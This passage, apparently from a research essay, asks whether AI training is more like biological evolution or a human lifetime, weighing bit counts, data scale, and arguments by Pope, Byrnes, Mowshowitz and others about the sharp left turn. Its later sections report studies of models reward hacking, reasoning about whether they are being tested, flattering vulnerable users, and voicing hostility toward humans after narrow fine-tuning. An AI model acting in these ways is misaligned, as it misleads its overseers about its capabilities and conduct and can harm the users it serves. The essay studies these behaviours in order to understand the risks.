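This is about 30,000 times less than the 10³⁸ FLOP she gives for an ordinary neural network with a long horizon, mainly because the model has 400,000 times fewer parameters and so needs less data.

Cotra considered two versions of the hypothesis. In one, researchers design a compact program that unfolds into a brain-sized model, as a genome does. She was quite sceptical of this version because each parameter would have to take part in more than 10 million operations per second, whereas parameters in ordinary networks take part in 1 to 100 each time the network runs. Researchers would also need to understand how genes build brains or invent something equally good, and gradient descent might not work on such a program.

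In the other version, the model is an ordinary large network, and the genome's size indicates only how much of the training must use slow feedback. Cotra found this more plausible but still had doubts. A mouse's genome is as large as a person's. And if an hour of experience per parameter were enough, training a model to pick up new video games as quickly as a person would have cost about $2.25 million, but nobody had done it by 2020. Language models have since become good at learning new tasks from a few examples in a prompt, mostly through training with quick feedback, so it is not clear that slow feedback is necessary.

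The anchor also assumes that the whole genome describes the brain. Using Worden's limit of 10 million bits for brain design instead would reduce the number of parameters 600-fold and lower the estimate to around 10³¹ FLOP.

### Where the information goes

The bit counts alone don't clearly put training closer to either process.

| Store | Bits | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Brain design added by selection (Worden's limit) | 10⁷ | 7.0 |
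| Human genome, maximum | 6 × 10⁹ | 9.8 |
| Reference model, at 0.8 to 3.6 bits per weight | 3.2 × 10¹¹ to 1.5 × 10¹² | 11.5 to 12.2 |
| Model with 5 trillion weights, at 3.6 bits each | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 13.3 |
| Adult synapses, at 1 to 4.7 bits each | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ to 7 × 10¹⁴ | 14.2 to 14.8 |

The reference model holds about two orders of magnitude more information than the genome and two to three orders less than a brain's synapses. A model with 5 trillion weights is closer to the brain than to the genome, and so is the reference model if we count only the part of the genome that describes the brain. But if an adult remembers 10⁹ bits, as Landauer estimated, a lifetime and a genome retain similar amounts of information, so we can't use this comparison to tell which one a model is closer to.

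How the information gets there is a better guide. An optimizer step directly changes the weights that produce the model's behaviour, and the next step starts from the updated weights. At 3.6 bits per weight, the reference run could have stored an average of about 1.3 million bits per step. Selection adds 600 bits per generation in Hledík and colleagues' generous example and less than one by Kimura's estimate. Selection can change only the genome, which affects behaviour through the long process of growing a brain, and it keeps nothing of what the parents learned.

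In this respect, training resembles a lifetime of learning. Experience also changes the connections that produce behaviour, and the brain builds on those changes throughout life. People forget, and later training batches can overwrite what a model learned from earlier ones. However, a developer can copy the finished weights, so a model's knowledge can outlast the machine it runs on.

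## The argument that scale places training nearer to evolution

A trained model's weights work more like synapses than like a genome, but many people still compare training with evolution, often because of how much data it takes. At its strongest, the argument from scale has four steps:

1. A training run takes in vastly more data than any person does.
2. People manage with so little because evolution gave them useful priors.
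3. A model starts from random weights, without those priors, so its training has to do evolution's work as well as a childhood's.
4. Training should therefore share evolution's features, including its tendency to produce creatures whose aims differ from what the process selected for.

The argument matters for AI risk because of its last step, which is about where motives come from. A child's motives grow out of rewards that evolution already fixed, such as food, warmth and company. A model has no such starting point, so whatever serves as its motives must come from a search for better scores. Evolution was also a search, and the motives it gave humans don't match what it selected for.

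### Who holds which steps

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a version of the first three steps in February 2026, in an interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*. He finds it really puzzling that pretraining uses trillions of tokens, when people never see trillions of words. He suggests that people get many of their priors from evolution, while language models are much more like blank slates. He therefore places pretraining "somewhere between the process of humans learning and the process of human evolution", and reinforcement learning in the same place. He places what a model learns from its prompt between people's long-term and short-term learning. Amodei said he didn't know the full answer and guessed that the puzzle probably doesn't matter. He drew no conclusion about what goals models will have.

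Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, made a similar comparison in October 2025 in another interview with Patel, *AGI is still a decade away*. He calls pretraining "crappy evolution" because it gives a network enough built-in knowledge and intelligence for reinforcement learning to work with. This comparison is about the role of pretraining, not its size. Karpathy is also wary of the analogy. Evolution built in a zebra's ability to run after its mother within minutes of birth, but he says "we're not actually running that process". Developers train models to imitate what people have put on the internet, and he says the results are more like ghosts than animals.

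Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) summarizes Yudkowsky as saying that the proper yardstick for training lies between evolution and a human childhood, but his own *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is more grudging. It is a fictional dialogue, partly about Cotra's forecast, and the relevant passage concerns how much computation it will take to build general AI. Yudkowsky suggests that people who insist on biological yardsticks could at least imagine "a spectrum between two bad anchors". The spectrum runs from the computation that evolution used to invent brains, which he puts at about 10⁴³ operations, to the computation that a single brain uses. Engineers move towards the brain as they learn more, and he reckons that gradient descent had already moved them ten orders of magnitude. He calls this "nothing but a clever argument", meant for people who would use such anchors anyway.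 The argument he makes with Soares, that AI will acquire unintended goals, starts from what natural selection produced and does not depend on the size of training runs.

The linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro make the most explicit argument from scale in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, a 2026 essay in the journal *Nordlyd*. They call training "hyper-accelerated, data-driven evolution", in which each gradient descent step is a small mutation and prediction error is the selection pressure. They use this comparison to defend the idea that children have an innate grammar against critics who say that language models learned grammar without one. They argue that if training is a kind of evolution, its success shows nothing about how children learn. But they reject the last step of the argument from scale, because they think models have no purposes beyond their training objective.

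Buckman gives several reasons to map training onto evolution, including the volume of text and the tendency of networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, put the data gap at six orders of magnitude and attribute it to "how much prior knowledge each brings to the data". *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) compares evolution with instruction tuning, the phase in which a pretrained model learns to follow requests. That phase uses a small fraction of the data in pretraining, so this comparison can't be based on scale.

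None of these sources argues from the size of training to the conclusion that models will have aims of their own.

| Holder | Basis for the comparison | Where training belongs | Conclusion about a model's aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Much more data than a person, random starting weights | Between evolution and human learning | None |
| Karpathy | Pretraining provides a starting point for further learning | A crude substitute for evolution that works differently | None |
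| Yudkowsky | Computation needed to build general AI | Between evolution and one brain, if one must use such yardsticks | Expects unintended aims, on other grounds |
| van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro | Thousands of years of reading, billions of updates | With evolution | No purposes beyond the objective |
| Buckman | Volume of text, forgetting, separate training and use | With evolution | None |
| Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich | Six orders of magnitude more text | Lacks an inherited prior, which artificial data can supply | None |

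### Thousands of years of reading

Models take in far more language than people do, about five orders of magnitude more for the reference run. Counting people's sensory input can close the gap in raw bits, but the essayist Gwern objects that the raw rate is meaningless because most of the input is so predictable.

However, a long distance from childhood doesn't put training close to evolution. For that, the argument also needs a measure of evolution's data, and nobody has a good one. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro use time instead. They say that a person would need about 2,855 years to read GPT-3's training text without stopping. They got this figure from ChatGPT, but the arithmetic is sound if the person reads 150 words a minute:

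225 billion words ÷ 150 words per minute ≈ 1.5 billion minutes ≈ 2,850 years

One person would need about 148,000 years to read the reference run's 11.7 trillion words. According to the essay, human language took tens to hundreds of thousands of years to evolve, which is a similar length of time but involved a whole population rather than one reader. A constant population of 10,000 people would accumulate about 1.5 billion years of experience in 148,000 years, and selection would act on differences in how many children they had.

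The essay also claims that a model goes through billions of updates, and so through more "generations" than have occurred in the history of life. This is wrong if an update is an optimizer step, since large pretraining runs take at most a few million steps, while the human line alone has had at least 100 million generations.

### Inherited knowledge or a better way of learning

The second step is plausible but ambiguous, since evolution could have given people knowledge, a better way of learning, or both. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, discussed the difference with Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025). He thinks evolution gave people a lot of help with seeing, hearing and moving, which their ancestors had to do well for hundreds of millions of years. But people also quickly and reliably learn mathematics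 and programming, which didn't exist until recently. He takes this as a sign that people may simply have "better machine learning, period".

Sutskever's point doesn't refute the second step, because a better way of learning would still be a product of evolution. But it makes the third step harder to defend, because more text can make up for missing knowledge, while it is less clear that it can make up for a worse learning rule. The experiments with child-sized datasets also make that step harder to defend for ordinary grammar, where models without inherited knowledge come close to human scores.

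Patel also thinks evolution supplied a way of learning rather than knowledge. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, replies that evolution does provide a lot of knowledge, or the seeds of it, in remarkably few bits. The zebra's ability to run is evidence for Mowshowitz's view, but it is very different from the facts about history and chemistry that a language model learns from its training text.

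### What random weights leave for training to do

A network's weights start out random, but engineers choose its architecture, optimizer and loss function before training begins. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro call the architecture a "digital genome" because it limits what the model can learn without determining it, much as an innate grammar would for a child. This comparison undermines their thesis, because if the architecture is the genome, then training sets the weights while the genome stays fixed, as when a child learns a language.

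Training does only part of what evolution did. Evolution shaped how synapses change, what feels rewarding, and some of what animals know at birth. Engineers choose a model's learning rule and objective, so training mainly has to supply knowledge and the ability to use it. It may also have to supply something like emotions. Sutskever describes a man who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that evolution built in emotions as a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. He thinks a model might learn an equivalent from text, but he isn't sure.

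According to Karpathy, pretraining fills the network with facts and also builds internal mechanisms for recognizing and continuing patterns, which let the model learn from its prompt. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the mechanisms, which he calls the "cognitive core". Mowshowitz doubts that the two can be separated so cleanly, because someone who knew far less would also think less well. If Karpathy is even partly right, corpus size is a poor measure of how much of evolution's work is done in training, because much of the text goes towards facts that no newborn knows.

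Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich tested how well a network can predict text when it has a prior for learning but no knowledge of any language. They trained a network with 300 million parameters on 150 billion bytes of artificial data, in which a different small random program generated each sequence. To predict the next byte, the network had to infer the program's regularities from the bytes so far. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on Wikipedia text in six languages. A predictor that guesses uniformly needs 8 bits to encode each byte. After a million bytes of context, the network needed 0.9 to 2.4 bits, depending on the language.

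A million bytes of English is about 170,000 words, or two weeks of adult speech at the rate in the Denver recordings. The network's whole training used about 1/400 as many bytes as the reference corpus contains. So a network can acquire a useful prior for learning languages without training on trillions of tokens, or on any human text. But this network only learned to predict bytes, which is far from understanding what a text means. On computer code, it needed 1.54 bits per byte, compared with 1.82 for PPMd, a conventional compression program that doesn't understand code.

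Other researchers are trying to find such priors automatically. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) describes a method that searches for programs whose output prepares a randomly initialized network to learn from human data. It cites earlier work in which networks learned language and code faster after training on simple artificial systems, such as formal languages. If these methods work well at large scale, developers could supply a prior separately, and ordinary pretraining would need to do much less of what evolution did for humans.

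### Skills learned after pretraining

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel objects to treating pretraining as a stand-in for evolution because pretrained models still need hundreds of experts to teach them each new skill. Companies that supply training data advertise for specialists to convert old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write market research. These experts write example answers, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. Patel compares this to a person needing decades of courses and millions of practice tasks to learn how to format a Word file.

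Patel also raised the objection with Amodei, asking why companies build so many practice environments to teach models particular programs, such as Slack, if models can learn quickly from what is in front of them. Amodei answered that Anthropic aims to train on enough different tasks that the model generalizes to others, rather than to cover every skill. He had seen this in pretraining. GPT-1, which was trained on a narrow collection of fiction, generalized poorly. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web, and when Amodei gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, although it had never seen that exact problem. Such generalization is a good reason to train on many tasks, but it doesn't explain why a model needs so many more examples than an educated person.

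A better answer is that the model learns quickly within its context, the text it is processing. Amodei says that models with a context of a million tokens are very good at learning and adapting within it. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that pretraining can give networks biases that let them learn from a few examples. On Buckman's mapping, Patel is comparing the wrong things. Learning from context corresponds to human learning, while adding a skill to the weights corresponds to more evolution, which we should expect to be slow.

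Patel has also offered a calculation that seems to support this answer. He told Karpathy that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has about 0.07 bits of weights for each token of its training text. When the finished model reads a text, its working memory grows by about 320 kilobytes per token, 35 million times as much. Karpathy agreed that the weights hold only a "hazy recollection" of the training text, while anything in the context is directly available. But this ratio compares storage space, not information learned. If each token carries about 4 bits of information, as estimated earlier, the model can learn at most about 60 times as much from a token in its context as its weights have room to store per training token.

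Learning from context also has limits that human learning does not. What a model learns this way disappears with the context unless someone saves it or trains the model on it, and what the model learned in training can override it. When Karpathy was writing a small clone of ChatGPT in 2025, he replaced a standard component with his own version, and his coding models kept trying to put the standard one back. Mowshowitz thinks developers could get around the lack of lasting memory, in principle by putting everything in the context, and that sample efficiency is the more important difference from people.

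Patel's objection therefore holds against the claim that pretraining brings a model's weights to the same point that evolution brings a newborn's brain. But pretraining does produce a fast learner, which is part of what evolution did. A person can learn something quickly and remember it for years, whereas a model learns quickly in its context but needs further training to keep what it learned. Amodei's view that a model's stages of learning fall between the human ones fits these facts better than the view that they match evolution and a lifetime exactly.

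### Doing evolution's job in a different way

Even if training has to do everything evolution did, it need not work the same way. A programmer who writes a walking routine for a robot does a job evolution did for the zebra, but that gives us no reason to expect the robot to fear lions. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich used no population, inheritance or survival to give their network a prior for learning languages.

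To predict that a model's aims will differ from its objective, we would have to know which features of evolution caused the mismatch in people and whether training shares them. Selection could act on a motive only through its effect on the number of surviving offspring. It also had to work through a small genome, which could specify simple rewards but not a detailed set of adult values. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck, and it keeps what each learner has learned, whereas Pope describes evolution as discarding it. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* similarly argues that particular properties of natural selection led it to produce an inner optimizer, a creature that pursues goals of its own, and that deep learning lacks these properties.

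People's taste for sugar became harmful when their surroundings changed, and this cause of mismatch also applies to models, which are used in situations that their training didn't cover. But it applies to a person who grew up in one place and moved to another too, so it doesn't favour evolution over a lifetime as the analogy.

The best support for the fourth step is a mathematical similarity that Buckman describes. Under certain assumptions, natural selection changes the average value of a trait in the direction that raises fitness fastest. Gradient descent likewise changes weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and backpropagation finds that direction far more efficiently. If this similarity makes unintended aims likely, it does so for a run of a thousand tokens as much as for one of 15 trillion, so the size of the run adds nothing to the argument except that a larger run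 can produce a more capable model.

The comparison with evolution settles little by itself. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro accept it fully and reach the opposite conclusion about aims. They argue that animals have goals because goals helped their ancestors survive, whereas a model only has to predict text. That reasoning may hold for pretraining, but developers now also use reinforcement learning to reward models for completing long tasks, and pursuing goals helps with those. A model could therefore acquire its own aims during reinforcement learning, which takes far fewer update steps than pretraining.

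## Why quantity may not decide which analogy applies

The argument from scale assumes that processes of similar size produce similar results. Pope argues that an analogy supports a prediction only if both processes share the mechanism behind the result. He imagines a car maker, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because it uses armed landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers also have to prevent fires, but they can't learn how from EVO-Inc.'s accidents, no matter how many cars it has built. If they applied its lessons, they might put armour between the driver and the wheels, which wouldn't stop a fuel tank from igniting.

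### Learners that die with what they know

Pope argues against a forecast that Nate Soares named the "sharp left turn" in 2022. Under this forecast, AI's abilities will at some point suddenly become general, and whatever had kept its behaviour acceptable will then stop working. People who expect this often cite human history. Brains grew over millions of years, but people went from stone tools to spacecraft in a few tens of thousands of years, with little further change to the brain.

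In Pope's account, this happened because evolution's inner loop, learning within a lifetime, made about a billion updates for every change to the genes, and culture then began to save some of what death had been erasing. Pope supposes that each generation passes on only one ten-thousandth of what it learns, and that a brain update adds as much information as a generation of selection. Culture then outpaces genes by a factor of

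(1.2 × 10⁹) ÷ 10,000 = 120,000

which he rounds to 100,000. He thinks the true factor may be higher, since a brain update probably adds more than a generation does.

The bit counts in the previous sections allow a rough check. If an adult retains 10⁹ bits, as Landauer estimated, one ten-thousandth of that is 100,000 bits per generation. Selection adds 0.29 bits per generation at Kimura's rate and up to 600 in Hledík and colleagues' example. Culture is then between 170 and 340,000 times faster. Pope's figure could be hundreds of times too high, but culture is still much faster than selection.

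Developers instead update one network and keep the result. Pope says that to repeat what happened to humans, a developer would have to build a learner whose own objective leaves out what the developer wants, give it billions of times more optimization than the process that selects it, and never intervene while it learns. Researchers have tried milder versions of this setup. In Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, an outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that an inner loop can learn new tasks quickly. The inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much compute as the outer one, and later researchers got about the same performance with almost no inner loop.

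Developers do discard something, because each new model starts again from random weights. Pope's answer is that new models use so much more compute than old ones that reusing the old compute would add little. If each year's largest run is five times the size of the last, all the earlier ones together come to

1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 + … = 1/4

of the current one. Recovering all of it would add 25%, which is tiny next to the gain from culture.

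Pope applies similar reasoning to goals. People alive today did all their learning in the modern world, so comparing them with ancestral people compares two training runs on different data. It doesn't show what happens when one trained system meets new situations. The argument works well for a love of video games, which each player acquires in life, but less well for the taste for sugar, because selection fixed that reward in the ancestral environment and people still carry it in the modern one.

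### How much evidence evolution still provides

Pope concludes that once we understand the mechanism and know that AI development lacks it, there is no reason to mention evolution in forecasts. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. He also asks why the inner learner needs billions of times more optimization, when being better at the relevant tasks should be enough. Finally, he argues that we would surely be less worried about AI if civilization had taken millions of years of steady progress to reach this point and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness. He concludes that what we actually observe must make us more worried.

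Pope replied in a comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that the imagined world is nearly impossible and that seeing it would contradict almost all his models of how optimization works. He would have expected the human jump whether or not some general law makes such jumps likely, so he doesn't count the jump as evidence for or against the law.

Probability theory shows how both can be partly right. Let *H* be the hypothesis that a general law exists and *E* the history we observe. The average of our possible conclusions, weighted by how likely each is, has to equal our starting belief:

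P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) × P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) × P(not *E*)

Suppose we give the general law a 50% probability and would lower that to 10% if we lived in Mowshowitz's imagined world. If that world had a 1% chance of being real, observing our own history raises the law's probability to 50.4%. If it had a 30% chance, the probability rises to 67%. Mowshowitz's test shows that evolution is some evidence for the law, but the strength of that evidence depends on how surprising human history would have been without a general law.

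That is hard to judge, because nobody knows exactly why human abilities grew so quickly. Many animals also learn from their elders. Young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching their mothers, and many songbirds learn their songs from older birds. If passing on knowledge was so valuable and the means already existed, it is unclear why only one lineage fully exploited it. Language, cooking or cooperation in larger groups may have mattered as much as passing on knowledge. Pope's rule requires us to understand the mechanism, and we only partly understand this one.

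Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on a mechanism that needs no nested loops. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they argue that gradient descent repeatedly strengthens whatever improves a model's scores soonest, even when this builds in an unintended drive. In their example, training often rewarded models for flattering users, and some models then kept doing it with people at risk of psychosis. Removing the nested loops from the comparison doesn't answer this argument. But the mechanism isn't specific to evolution, since a child who gets attention for flattery can also become a flatterer.

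A difference in mechanism isn't necessarily reassuring. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that selection works through a small genome while gradient descent adjusts every parameter, but argues that this makes human-like kindness less likely in AI. On its account, our ancestors had to look like good friends, and with few genes to work with, the simplest solution was for them to actually care about their friends. A large network has room for thousands of separate patterns of friendly conversation, so it can seem friendly without caring. This is plausible, but pretraining also gives models a detailed picture of how people who do care behave, and reinforcement could build on that.

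In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the pessimist admits that gradient descent and natural selection differ but denies that the differences affect his conclusion. Whether he is right depends on whether training shares the features of evolution that produced the mismatch in people.

### Evolution as a search for learning algorithms

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor match for training, but his reason concerns who designs what. He explained it in a 2021 post, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence). The version below comes from his later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*.

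| In people | In AI |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code for building and training a model |
| Learning within a lifetime | The training run |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained model |
| Evolution | At most, an automated search over a few settings, such as the learning rate or the network's layout |

On this view, evolution searched over brain architectures, learning rules and reward functions, and engineers now do most of that work by hand. Byrnes expects this to continue because automated search works best for programs that take little compute to run, so a computer can test millions of them, and are too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers. It suits learning algorithms less well, since they follow fairly simple principles and testing one can take weeks on a supercomputer. Giving a thousand candidate algorithms one full run each, at the size of the reference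 run, would use 3.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 76 times as much as Grok 4. If Byrnes is right, anyone looking for evolution's counterpart in AI should count how many training runs developers compare, because making a single run longer does not make it more like evolution.

The 2021 post also states when the evolution analogy would apply:

- An automated outer process searches for an inner algorithm.
- The outer process does most of the real design work, and people can't say how the result operates.
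- The inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, without the outer process still running.

Today's language models arguably meet all three conditions. Gradient descent finds the weights, researchers understand only parts of what the weights do, and the weights stay fixed while people use the model. Byrnes had considered GPT-3 and set it aside because he doubted that this kind of system could reach general intelligence on its own. He expected general intelligence to require continuous learning, as when a person uses what they worked out five seconds ago to think the next thought. Models with fixed weights have since become far more capable than GPT-3, partly by writing out their reasoning and reading it back. His criteria therefore give more support to the evolution analogy than his table does. None of the criteria depends on size, so they would fit a small language model as well as a large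 one.

Byrnes thinks AI training could produce unintended aims even if a human lifetime is a better analogy for it than evolution. In his story, a demigod named Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago. She wants them to leave many descendants, so she gives them a powerful learning algorithm and sensible rewards, such as pain for injuries and pleasure for sweet food. She tests her design in Africa and then leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, contraceptives, drugs that suppress the hunger she designed, and people exploring imaginary landscapes from their chairs. These unintended aims arise from the rewards Ev chose and many lifetimes of learning, without natural selection.

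Byrnes also thinks Pope's history covers how culture passes ideas on but leaves out how people judge which ideas make sense and build on the ones that survive. An AI that did all of this by itself could move far beyond its training data and face choices that its developers never considered. *A lens on the sharp left turn* combines the two accounts and concludes that the danger depends on the degree of supervision rather than on cycles of birth and death. Ev's people went unsupervised for 100,000 years. For AI, the corresponding quantity would be how long a system acts and learns without anyone checking it, which the size of its pretraining corpus doesn't measure.

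### Changing only the amount

A lifetime of learning would not become evolution just because it involved more data and compute, so quantity may not decide which analogy applies. Suppose that a person lived long enough to read 15 trillion words, which would take about 171,000 years at 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day. They would take in more language than the reference run did, and at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, their brain would perform about 140 times as many operations. But it would still be one brain changing its own synapses, with no offspring to inherit variations and no change to its genome.

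We would know very little about this person, though. Pope expects someone who loves dogs to go on wanting a world with dogs, but that expectation is based on people who live for less than a century. Nobody has seen what happens to human values after two thousand lifetimes of reading. Such a long life would still be a life, but ordinary lives might not be a reliable guide to it.

Suppose that selection acts on a hundred animals in each of ten generations. If each animal lives for a year and its brain performs 10¹³ FLOP/s, the thousand animals perform about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in total, a third of the central estimate for one human lifetime. This process is clearly selection, even though it involves less compute than a childhood and fewer steps (only ten).

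A Siberian breeding programme shows that selection can change animals' behaviour within ten generations. Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in 1959, starting with 130 animals. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the work, reported in 1999 that 18% of the pups born in the tenth generation were in the tamest class, which sought out human contact and licked the experimenters like dogs. The team had not trained them. Selection had mostly brought together gene variants that the foxes already carried. However, ten generations could not have produced an animal that invents contraception. The mismatch between human wants and reproductive success needed a long history because evolution took that long to produce creatures able to find new ways of getting what they wanted.

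The foxes also differ from wild animals because people chose what to reward. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that breeding is therefore the closer match for AI training, since developers choose the text, the tasks and the scores. Dogs are fairly well suited to living with people because people bred them in the surroundings where they would live. Whether selection is deliberate does not depend on how long the process runs.

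Finally, suppose a new optimizer needed only a thousandth of the data. The reference run would shrink to 15.6 billion tokens, or 78 childhoods' worth, and its compute would fall to 3.8 × 10²² FLOP, about a twenty-sixth of a lifetime's. The data gap with a child would drop from 4.9 orders of magnitude to 1.9. If the new optimizer arrived at exactly the same weights, the model would behave identically in every situation, so its aims could not depend on whether the amount of training was closer to evolution's or to a childhood's.

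A real optimizer of this kind would probably arrive at different weights. It might use fewer tokens by making better use of each slope, in which case the model's behaviour might change little. Or it might rely on strong assumptions about which patterns are likely, which would also influence what the model does in unfamiliar situations. The token count is the same either way, so we would have to examine the optimizer to tell which.

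### What longer training can change

The best case for taking quantity seriously is that some solutions appear only after long training. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock. In one example, the network memorized its training problems within 1,000 steps but took close to a million to solve new ones equally well. Someone who stopped training early would have concluded that the network could only memorize. Similar delays may be rarer in large pretraining runs, which mostly use each text once or a few times, whereas these small networks saw tiny datasets over and over.

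Longer training can also fit the flaws of an objective more closely. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this in 2022 by letting one large reward model stand in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it and then optimized language models against the imitations. They measured how far a model had moved from its starting point by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The true score, *R*, followed one formula for reinforcement learning and another for selection, in which the model writes several answers and keeps the one that the imitation scores highest:

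reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

selection: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

The constants α and β depend on the method and on the size of the reward models. With both methods, the true score rises and then falls, peaking at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning and *d* = α/(2β) for selection. Past the peak, further optimization makes the answers worse while the imitation's score keeps improving.

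This is good evidence that the amount of optimization matters. But the amount matters for both learning and selection, so this evidence can't show that a long training run resembles evolution. The distance a model moves from its starting point is also different from the number of tokens it processes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward, gets worse as a model moves away from the kind of answers the reward model was trained on. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving too far.

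Recent experiments show reward hacking developing both slowly and quickly. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), researchers rewarded a Qwen3 model for picking the better of two research ideas and for using the right format. As training approached 24,000 steps, its answers became extremely long and its rewards fell. The answers then shrank to nine tokens, with no written reasoning, and the rewards recovered. The researchers call this a clear case of reward hacking, and a shorter run would have missed it. But this was a single run, the reward had never required reasoning, and the change came after a breakdown in training, so it may have been partly an accident.

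*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies reward hacking in training runs of only 200 steps. It uses models from late 2024, before reinforcement learning on checkable answers became standard, so that any hacking would come from the study's own training. A model can learn to cheat in a short run if the environment makes cheating easy.

The direction of the weight changes during training may matter as well as their number. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared clean runs with runs in which models learned to exploit shortcuts in mathematics problems. The main direction of the weight changes shifted much more in the runs with shortcut exploitation. Restricting the changes to directions taken from a clean run delayed the exploitation and better preserved performance. So two equally long runs can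 end differently, but length still matters because the restriction only delayed the exploitation.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, use "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone is testing or grading the model. They studied a stretch of reinforcement learning from the training of OpenAI's frontier model o3, before any safety training. OpenAI reports that by the end, the metagaming in some scenarios had become so elaborate that the researchers struggled to say whether the model thought it was being tested. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a similar increase when models were trained further for capabilities after safety training, though the researchers did not study this in depth. Students who sit many exams also learn to guess what the examiner wants, so this change is at least as easy to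 predict from a human lifetime as from evolution.

More training doesn't help if the examples leave the goal ambiguous. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a video game agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. A million more levels of the same kind would have given it no reason to change, but moving the coin would have.

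Finally, quantity can show how much a learner had to find out for itself. Suppose a learner initially gives the correct hypothesis a probability of *P*. To make that hypothesis about as likely as all the others together, it needs roughly

−log₂ *P* bits of evidence

This is 10 bits if *P* is one in a thousand and 20 if it is one in a million. A learner that needs a great deal of data may therefore have started with few useful assumptions, which is a reason for caution about the lifetime analogy. But, as with the data gap, we can't tell from the number of tokens whether the cause is poor assumptions or a poor way of learning.

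### Doing without either analogy

Some people would drop both comparisons. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. They have a stake in the question because they run Mechanize, a company whose work critics say endangers the world. But their complaint applies equally to comparisons that make AI look safe. *What role should evolutionary analogies play*, a review of forecasts about how fast AI will advance, found that many people are confused about how to use evolution in such forecasts.

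Even people who use these analogies set limits on them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns against generic biological comparisons, such as ranking language models with insects or lizards, because gradient descent differs so much from natural selection. In a footnote to *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope says he doesn't consider human learning especially informative about AI, only more informative than evolution, which he calls a very low bar.

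Some results would also have surprised anyone relying on either analogy. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. People who write careless code don't usually develop such views. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* cites such sudden changes as a reason to study gradient descent directly, and suggests that they may come from the way backpropagation changes weights. The training on flawed code was tiny compared with GPT-4o's pretraining, so the amount of training would have been a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changed.

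Direct study is difficult too, because the predictions people most disagree about concern systems more capable than any available for experiments. Whether a result from today's models holds for different models again depends on which mechanisms they share.
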